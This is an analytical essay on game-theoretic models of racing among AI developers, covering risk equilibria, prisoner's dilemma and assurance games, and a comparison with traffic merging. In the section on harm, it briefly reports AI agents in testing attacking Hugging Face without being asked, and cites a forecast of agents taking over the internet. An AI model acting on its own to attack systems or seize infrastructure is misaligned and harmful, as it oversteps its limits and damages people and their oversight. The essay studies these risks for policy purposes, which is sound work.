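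Suppose the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and the strength of a developer's technology has a moderate effect on its chance of winning (an exponent of 3 in Polborn's formula). In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two developers and 6.1 percent with three. With five, the formula gives 4.5 percent, but it ensures only that no developer would gain from a small increase in recklessness. A developer would still gain from a larger one, and ruling that out too raises the figure to about 4.7 percent. The risk still falls as developers are added, but more slowly than the formula implies.

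Polborn's explanation is that a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others die with it, while a little extra recklessness is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. But this holds for the best equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too, because a developer that was cautious alone would lose the race without making anyone safer.

Gan's model helps explain the disagreement. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, with safety work fixed at 5 percent. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario as an assumption, so only the comparisons are results.

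An industry acting together would accept another month of delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is what the delay costs in postponed profits. A developer racing alone needs a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the 0.25 percent cost of waiting, κ is how much the contest rewards a head start, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three developers this comes to 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much. Gan chose κ so that three developers would race at the speed in the scenario, so the size of the contest's effect partly reflects that choice.

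The first term grows with N because each developer's own research causes only 1/N of the danger. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a developer that becomes more reckless than the rest raises the whole chance of catastrophe by itself, so it has more reason to hold back. Gan also tried holding constant the danger that each developer adds. Each one could then slow down when rivals joined, much as Polborn predicts, but the total risk still rose in every case as the number of developers went from one to five, because there were more places for something to go wrong. Whether another rival makes the world safer therefore depends on whether it adds a new source of danger or only competes for the prize.

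The models also differ on what happens if one developer slows down. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down too when a firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps when it loses, where N is the number of developers. Otherwise, they speed up. The condition always holds with two developers, but with five the prize would have to be more than 15 times what a losing developer keeps.

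Researchers agree more about the effect of decisiveness, meaning how much a slight lead improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues, Polborn, and Gan all generally find that more decisive races are more dangerous. In Gan's model, halving the contest's sensitivity to a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

### Why fear of disaster may not slow anyone down

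Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if enough firms are competing, they keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation is that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether it took part or not, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm 100 and has a 30 percent chance of happening if the other firms race. If this firm joins in, the chance rises to 32 percent, but the firm gets a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff is −30 if it stays out and −32 + 0.68 × 0.2 × 50, or −25.2, if it joins. So the firm joins, even though its payoff would be 0 if nobody raced.

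*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. It argues that the usual logic of nuclear deterrence fails because a country that thinks falling behind means certain doom will prefer a slim chance of survival as the leader.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium but keeping pace with safety research is, and in between, either can happen. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by 1. If the danger above the safety line is constant, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium when disasters would arrive at a rate of at least 0.5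 per unit of time, and racing stops being one above a rate of 1.

These results differ because they depend on how much a cautious firm can achieve by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader determines how dangerous the situation is, so it can avoid the danger for a while by slowing down, even if its rival keeps racing to catch up. In the example with the 30 percent chance, a firm that drops out removes very little of the risk. The second case may be closer to the position of one developer among several at the front.

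### When a lead makes things worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a larger lead always allows the leader to be more careful. But the losing team also does no harm there, because it stops work once the race is over. If a trailing developer can instead deploy a dangerous system of its own, a gap between developers may be riskier than a tie.

Stafford and colleagues consider two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment is completely safe, so a state that waits may reach that level without taking that risk.

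They compare the states to runners. Runners who are level have a good chance of winning fairly, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly behind has a chance only if they cut corners. In their model, a gap is therefore riskier than a tie if enmity is high and the trailing state's technology is good enough to win. Otherwise the trailing state waits until it has caught up, and a tie is usually more dangerous. The results are similar with more than two states, although with three, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one behind.

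This comparison assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. A close race could be much worse if each state expected the other to act recklessly, as evenly matched teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Even a comfortable lead over a rival may not make the leader more cautious. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader not far ahead of safety research may pause and let its rival catch up. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

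Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed the model so that the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too. This makes both states less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions, which provide only part of the safety. When neither state knows its own capability, both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.5, each chooses a quarter less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided it would have chosen less than complete safety in that case.

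### Safer methods and faster racing

Better safety techniques make a technology race less dangerous if developers keep doing what they did before, but developers may respond by doing something riskier.

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and start with one state ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back and wait. If they draw level before either has mastered the technology, they deploy the weaker version, which has a 5 percent chance of disaster. If the risk from the most powerful version is below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy their most powerful version at once. A safety improvement that cuts this risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore starts a race and, with the example's other numbers, raises the overall chance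 of disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent.

Further improvements lower the risk again, because the states are already deploying their most powerful version. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety technique until it would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

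Gan finds a milder version of this effect. Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If three developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

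Safety research can encourage restraint if it advances fast enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that keep pace with safety research give up less growth when it advances faster, so they are more willing to keep pace. But reducing the danger of running ahead of safety research favours racing, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. The effect of a safety advance therefore depends on whether it lets developers build more capable systems without danger or only makes a dangerous gamble somewhat less likely to fail.

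### What if safety work pays for itself?

All these models assume that developers can be safer only by giving up something in the race. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, a reader objected that teams might have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. Careful engineering can prevent expensive mistakes, and customers may pay more for a system they can rely on.

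The two-team formula can also cover safety measures that reduce a team's score by less. If each unit of safety takes a units off a team's score instead of 1, the trailing team has to give up d/a of safety, rather than d, to overcome a lead of d. The leader can therefore hold a safety level of d/(ae), where e is the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 raises that level from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. In this example, the leader chooses complete safety once a is 0.4 or less.

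Higher sales can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which team gets them. If the trailing team keeps some customers after losing, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 0.6 to it instead of 0.5, this works like lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. But if customers pay extra only for the winner's system, so that a successful win is worth 1.2 instead of 1, the trailing team has more reason to undercut the leader on safety. The leader's safety level falls to 0.34, and the chance of disaster rises to 66 percent.

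More realistically, some safety work probably helps a team compete and the rest does not. Making a system follow its users' instructions makes it easier to sell, but precautions against a rare catastrophe may never attract a customer. Suppose that safety work raises a team's score up to some level k, and that each further unit lowers the score by one unit, as in the original model. Neither team would go below k, because doing so would lower its score. The leader can then maintain a safety level of d/e or k + d, whichever is higher.

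With the same lead and enmity, a k of 0.1 changes nothing, because k + d is 0.3 and the leader's safety level was already 0.4. The self-financing part makes a difference only above 0.2, the level at which the trailing team stopped cutting precautions. A k of 0.4 raises the leader's level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 40 percent. The effect is largest when the teams are tied. In the original formula, two tied teams take no precautions and disaster is certain, while a k of 0.4 lowers the chance to 60 percent.

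## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would race whatever its rivals did, but in an assurance game it would race only if they raced too. People who agree that AI developers are racing disagree about which game describes the race, and some think neither does. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first.

### Nobody can afford to slow down alone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. They said no company could hold back by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this the classic prisoner's dilemma, since AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat.

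*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and adds a ranking for humanity:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 (humanity 4) | 1, 4 (humanity 2) |
| **A races** | 4, 1 (humanity 2) | 2, 2 (humanity 1) |

Both sides race, which is the worst result for humanity. The essay compares this with overfishing, which also begins as a prisoner's dilemma. Fleets that cheat eventually deplete the fish, so cheating becomes less and less profitable, and everyone can see the damage. By contrast, AI developers don't use up the prize by racing, and much of what they do is invisible to their rivals.

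People who want the United States to race often assume similar payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. He concluded that an arms control agreement would be very unstable in a tight race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, and argue that this is the wrong model.

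The employees' statement fits an assurance game as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. If slowing down alone is ruinous, a developer in either game will race when its rivals do. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would keep racing even after seeing all its rivals slow down, and the employees didn't claim that in the words Axios quotes.

That developers are racing doesn't settle the question either. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do. Whether the cities should race depends on what is inside the horse.

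### Thin ice

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, had made a similar argument in TIME in 2023. In her example, a crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone can get there by stepping carefully, but if someone sprints, the ice may break under them all. One person considers sprinting anyway, because Bob might sprint and would be less careful. This person's main reason is a guess about Bob, and it would be much weaker if Bob were clearly walking.

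Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already put the idea into numbers. Building a powerful system costs 1, and whoever builds alone takes 10 from the other side. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each side 10 and leaves nothing to take. The expected payoffs are:

| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
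| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so this is an assurance game. The type of game depends on the chance of catastrophe, p. If the rival holds back, a side expects 9 − 20p by building and 0 by holding back too, so building is better only if p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, a side expects −1 − 10p by building too and −10 by holding back, so building is better only if p is below 90 percent. Grace's game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent and an assurance game between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Grace made up the stakes, so these percentages apply only to this example.

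*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a more general version of the game. If neither side builds, neither gains or loses anything. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its system and loses D if it doesn't, so building alone is better than not building only when the chance of losing control is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a side that doesn't build loses nothing if its rival doesn't build either.

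This last point holds only if restraint means stopping. If the developers just slow down, one of them will still finish second, and the fear of finishing second matters again. One reader of the essay also doubted that leaders fear disaster so much more than they want to win, because a leader might hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, to the United States and China. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to be at the owner's mercy might attack first. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would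 be a deadly threat if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Another of their examples shows how much each state's choice depends on what it expects. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building to below 10 percent, the United States would do better not to build.

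*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, contains the best reply to the thin-ice argument. Tan's model starts when the race is already under way and each side expects the other to deploy. If a disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, the harm lowers the payoffs for waiting and deploying by the same amount, so a bigger disaster is no more of a deterrent. Tan also expects smaller accidents to fail as warnings, because they leave the prize for winning intact.

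This result and the thin-ice argument are compatible. In an assurance game, racing is the best response to a rival that races, and Tan assumes the rival will race. The disagreement is over whether developers can still change what they expect of each other.

### Developers who want to race

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*) that AI companies don't have a coordination problem, because too many of them don't want to slow down. He thinks some don't believe in the risks, and he suspects that others would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history.

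Karnofsky said that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit ambitious people more easily. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the field, he would expect only a slight slowdown, mostly from the loss of talent. He therefore sees nothing inherently unethical about competing. Refusing to litter makes sense as a rule because others who think the same way will follow it too, but he doubts that other developers' choices are linked to his in that way.

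Game theorists call a game of this kind deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses these payoffs for each round:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A races** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

As in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. But here both players also prefer both racing to both being careful, so they have no reason to negotiate an agreement to be careful.

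These payoffs leave out the danger that builds up over many rounds. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 each. Two players who always race can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent, both would do better by being careful. Developers who think they are in a deadlock may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma.

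Karnofsky's thought experiment also doesn't test what he wants it to. If one company withdrew from a prisoner's dilemma, its rivals would keep racing and be glad of the better odds, so we can't tell from their reaction whether they would prefer a joint slowdown. A better test is whether they would accept a limit that bound all of them. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a related doubt, asking whether companies that feared an embarrassing accident might ease off a little with one fewer competitor. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company he is defending. His argument shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it would be good to have evidence about the other companies that doesn't come from one of their competitors.

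### A pace that is nearly right

A joint slowdown is worth pursuing only if developers are going much faster than would be best. Sharpe (2025) argued in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that building AGI isn't inevitable. A commenter on the essay agreed that competition speeds up AI but doubted that the resulting pace is much faster than society should want.

The commenter's main reason was that developers would suffer in a disaster themselves and would also receive a large share of AI's benefits, so they already have good reason to avoid recklessness. Politics can also push the pace below the best one. Export controls, tariffs and regulation slow AI at everyone's expense, while the politicians and lobbyists behind them collect the credit. On this view, the payoffs might look like this:

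| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 2.9, 2.9 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but each developer would gain only 0.1 by escaping it. A treaty wouldn't be worth having if negotiating and enforcing it used up more than that. Outsiders waiting for a new medicine might even prefer the race.

Another participant replied that a developer counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors are already creating, while a small lead can mean huge profits instead of bankruptcy. Private and public interests could therefore differ widely, as they do in Gan's model. Harm to people who own no part of any developer would make them differ even more.

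The commenter argued that if AI companies really wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for it, and the commenter knew of none that did. Since then, Axios reports, Anthropic has called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company helped shape the employees' petition. By that test, the commenter's view looks weaker than it did in 2025. But companies can have other motives for supporting limits. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits.

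### Where racing stops paying

Much of this disagreement comes down to how likely a disaster is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth V₁ and coming second V₂. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays when

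(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c.

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this inequality holds, and in an assurance game if the shared cost c is larger than the left side. When V₁ is 100, V₂ is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24, so the game becomes an assurance game when c exceeds 24.

In this model, a second racer adds no danger, so a country always does better by accelerating if its rival does. Suppose instead that racing can end in ruin, which costs each side 100 and leaves no prize for anyone. The chance of ruin is zero if both are cautious, q if one races, and 1.5q if both race. With the same prizes, the expected payoffs are:

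| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 60 | 36 − 136q |
| **Race** | 84 − 184q | 60 − 240q |

Racing is the better reply to a cautious rival only if q is below 13 percent, and to a racing rival only if q is below 23 percent. The table below gives an example from each range.

| Chance of ruin if one races | If both race | Payoffs against a cautious rival | Payoffs against a racing rival | Game |
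|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | Cautious 60, race 74.8 | Cautious 29.2, race 48 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 30% | Cautious 60, race 47.2 | Cautious 8.8, race 12 | Assurance game |
| 30% | 45% | Cautious 60, race 28.8 | Cautious −4.8, race −12 | Caution is always better |

If the loss from ruin is 1,000 instead of 100, the boundaries fall from 13 and 23 percent to about 2 and 4 percent. They depend just as much on how much danger a second racer adds. If the second racer added none, racing would be the better reply to a racing rival however large the loss from ruin, as in Tan's model. If the second racer added as much as the first, the two boundaries would meet at 13 percent and there would be no assurance game.

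### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Each developer acts on its own estimate of the chance of ruin, so a less worried developer may race even when the other would prefer that both be cautious. Suppose A thinks the chance is 5 percent if one developer races, and B thinks it is 20 percent. A will race whatever B does. B would stay cautious if A did, but it knows that A will race, so it races too, even though it believes the chance of ruin is 30 percent when both race. If B instead put the chance of ruin from one developer racing at 30 percent, it would stay cautious, and A would come first four times out of five.

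Better information about each other's conduct wouldn't help here, because B's suspicion of A is correct. An enforceable agreement could help, because A also prefers joint caution (60) to a joint race (48). But if A thought there was no danger, it would value joint caution and a joint race equally, and any profit from having a product sooner would make it prefer the race. It would then be one of Karnofsky's willing racers, with the same interests as everyone else but a different estimate of the risk.

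In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead rival AI developers and all say that AI could be extremely dangerous, couldn't simply agree to pause together. Part of the answer may be that they all call the risk serious but are on different sides of the 13 percent line. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have given estimates of 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero".

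Developers who agree about the danger can also be in different games if one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If the loser gets nothing and a small lead matters a lot (an uncertainty of 0.1 in the paper's formulas), two level states are bound to race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. They are bound to pause when it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, and in between they are in an assurance game.

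If one state has a lead somewhat larger than the advantage a state gets by racing (0.2 against 0.15), and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The trailing state will race whatever the leader does, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues assume that the states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

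### What each game calls for

In an assurance game, how much developers need to trust each other depends on the danger. With the payoffs above and a 20 percent chance of ruin if one developer races, a developer does better by being cautious if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will be cautious too. If the chance of ruin is 14 percent, barely high enough to make this an assurance game, the developer has to be 84 percent sure. Shared evidence that the danger is greater than developers had thought can therefore encourage cooperation as much as evidence that a rival is trustworthy.

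Katzke and Futerman favour verification, but inspectors who look closely enough to catch a cheat may also learn military secrets. Citing work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, they describe this as a main reason arms control is rare. They expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, which would probably need enormous data centres that a state could keep apart from its military computing. Verification would be much harder if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites.

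Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, which verification alone doesn't do. In the example with a 5 percent chance of ruin, a penalty of more than 14.8 for racing would produce an assurance game, and one of more than 18.8 would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. Tan recommends making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. Unlike the harm from a shared disaster, liability falls only on the developer that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. But a disaster could leave no court to enforce liability, so the threat of it has to deter unsafe deployment beforehand.

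Penalties can also restrain developers who want to race, but someone else has to impose them. Such developers are in a deadlock and have a reason to lobby against a rule that binds everyone, whereas developers in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to ask for one. Karnofsky, who believes many companies want to race, told 80,000 Hours that getting the risk really low would require government policy and the same rules for everyone.

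If developers are in different games, a single rival that isn't worried can undermine a voluntary agreement among those that are. A rule that restrains that rival also helps the others, because they no longer have to race for fear of it. But if the present pace is close to the best, such a rule would delay the benefits of AI for little gain in safety.

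## Where does the traffic comparison fail for AI developers?

Drivers at a merge and AI developers can both get ahead at other people's expense. But they differ in what they stand to win or lose, how well they can see what their rivals are doing, and who makes the rules. Some of these differences make cooperation harder for developers, and others make it easier.

### The harm and the prize

A driver who forces a way into a queue delays each car behind by a few seconds, and the delay ends when the queue clears. A developer's mistake could do far more harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars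 of damage. This is a forecast from someone arguing for a slowdown, but even a much smaller accident would be far worse than a traffic delay.

A bigger shared loss gives developers more reason to cooperate than drivers have, but it also makes learning by trial and error too dangerous. Pennsylvania and Indiana could try opposite merging rules and lose little if one worked badly. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting to see how AI systems fail after release could expose the public to irreversible harm. Being generous is also riskier for developers. A driver loses only 2 seconds by letting one car in to see whether others will return the favour, but a developer that delays a product by six months to see whether its rivals will do the same could lose its best customers.

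A driver who cuts in at a merge mostly harms other drivers and may be stuck in the queue the next day, so nearly everyone has some interest in a fair rule. But most of the people an unsafe AI system could harm will never run an AI company. They have no safety work of their own to offer or withhold in return for a developer's care, so they depend on governments, customers and employees to press for it. An agreement that protects them is therefore harder to reach, even if the developers get along.

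The comparison also fails because an AI developer's lead may grow. A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, while a driver who gains 50 places can't use the new position to hold everyone else back. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, write that participants in the race between the two countries believe the winner will "rule the world". That belief discourages restraint whether or not it is true. An essay in Lawfare disputes that the race must be won no matter what, but it quotes politicians from both main US parties who describe falling behind China as a serious danger.

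### What rivals can see

It is much harder for AI developers than for drivers to know whether their rivals are cooperating, because everyone nearby can see a car cut in, but people outside a company can't see it skip a test. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety passengers can't judge for themselves. They add that if an agreement is vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. For example, two developers could both spend six months testing, while one of them chose tests its system was sure to pass.

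Inspection can make up for some of this. In August 2025, OpenAI and a rival published joint safety research meant to reveal blind spots in each company's own evaluations, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading developer, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks, and Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told them that the arrangement would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details. Inspections give rivals little assurance if the developer can send the inspectors away when they find a problem.

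### A few developers who know each other

Cooperation is easier for the leading AI developers than for drivers in a queue. The drivers are strangers who will probably never meet again, while the developers are a handful of companies that watch each other's every release, so each can respond later to what the others do now. The companies can also talk to each other. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. They can also share safety research, so that one company's work makes its rivals' products safer.

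Developers may also gain more from a good reputation than drivers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's influence, so his account warrants some doubt, but the mechanism is plausible, and courteous drivers have no similar way to benefit.

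Having only a few developers also has a drawback, because each one's choice matters more. If one driver in 100 pushes in, the others lose a few seconds, but if one developer in five ignores a slowdown, it may take the lead, and the other four may abandon the slowdown too. Askell and colleagues also note that very fast progress could make the race more like a single encounter, because rivals would have less time to respond.

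Developers can sign contracts, which drivers can't, but US antitrust law may forbid the contracts that would help most. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement between competitors to limit output. Courts usually condemn such agreements without considering the reasons for them. Even a court that did consider the reasons might not accept safety as one. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered the public.

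The legal risk depends on how firm the arrangement is. Felstead sees little danger if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the most if they all sign a formal agreement. Commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help prove that competitors had made an agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit has already accused the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety agreements but thought guidance from regulators would be useful. Drivers don't face this legal risk because the state asks them to take turns.

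### Signs, police and newcomers

A road authority can put up signs, paint lanes and send police to deal with drivers who ignore them. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to build or deploy. Six US companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Some US states have their own laws on advanced AI. Without a stronger authority, developers have to do more of the rule-making and enforcement themselves. Felstead thinks a law requiring them to stop at specified danger levels would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy.

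Such a law would have to define the rule, and even people who want to slow AI down disagree about what it should be. Amodei says "pacing" means taking enough time to make models safe, without halting progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes it as controlling when developers in a given place can build AI above a set level of capability. The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a looser definition from Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop.

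This disagreement resembles the confusion between early and late merging. A developer that keeps building powerful models while evaluators watch is cooperating by Amodei's standard but heading for disaster by Häggström's. Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue. Truck drivers who straddle two lanes to block queue jumpers may be just as sure that they are protecting everyone else.

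A driver who arrives late still has to go through the same bottleneck and can see the signs and the queue, but a new AI developer can start in another country without having agreed to any rules. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Newcomers may also resent rules they had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies from one country agreeing on how fast the technology should advance. The closest equivalent to a physical bottleneck may be the supply of electricity and water to data centres. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that governments could limit access to both, though she considers a coordinated slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present.

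### How strangers manage to take turns

Drivers can't negotiate, sign contracts or inspect each other's plans. Even so, in some of the roadwork trials, signs were enough to make merging more orderly. A clear convention can replace a good deal of trust, because drivers who both know that the lanes take turns, one car at a time, don't need to know anything else about each other.

The convention also limits what a driver can gain by cheating. When two equal lines are taking turns, a driver who goes out of turn gains only one place, which is worth 2 seconds. If forcing a way in causes a 3-second stall, as in the queue example, that driver gets through 1 second later than by waiting. With these numbers, drivers gain nothing by cutting in, even without police or fines.

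The best argument for applying the comparison to AI is that developers would find an agreement much easier to keep if breaking it gained them almost nothing. Drivers at a merge gain so little by cutting in only because everyone can see whose turn it is and the next turn comes a few seconds later. Developers can discuss a rule at length, but so far they have none as obvious as taking turns.

### What would it mean for developers to take turns?

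In 2018 OpenAI suggested one possible order, in which the project in front would go first. Askell and colleagues quote its promise that if a careful project with suitable values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But rivals would have to agree on how close the project was and whether its values were good enough, and each would have reasons to dispute both. A developer that helps a rival build AGI may also never get a comparable opportunity, whereas a driver who lets one car in goes next.

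Developers could also take turns releasing their most advanced models, but one release might be a minor improvement and the next a huge advance, so the turns would be unequal. A company waiting its turn could keep using its new model internally to build a better one. A court could also see a shared release schedule as an agreement to restrict output.

Felstead describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model if tests show it has dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume after dealing with the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. This is more like a traffic light than a zipper merge, and someone has to choose the tests and decide which models are similar.

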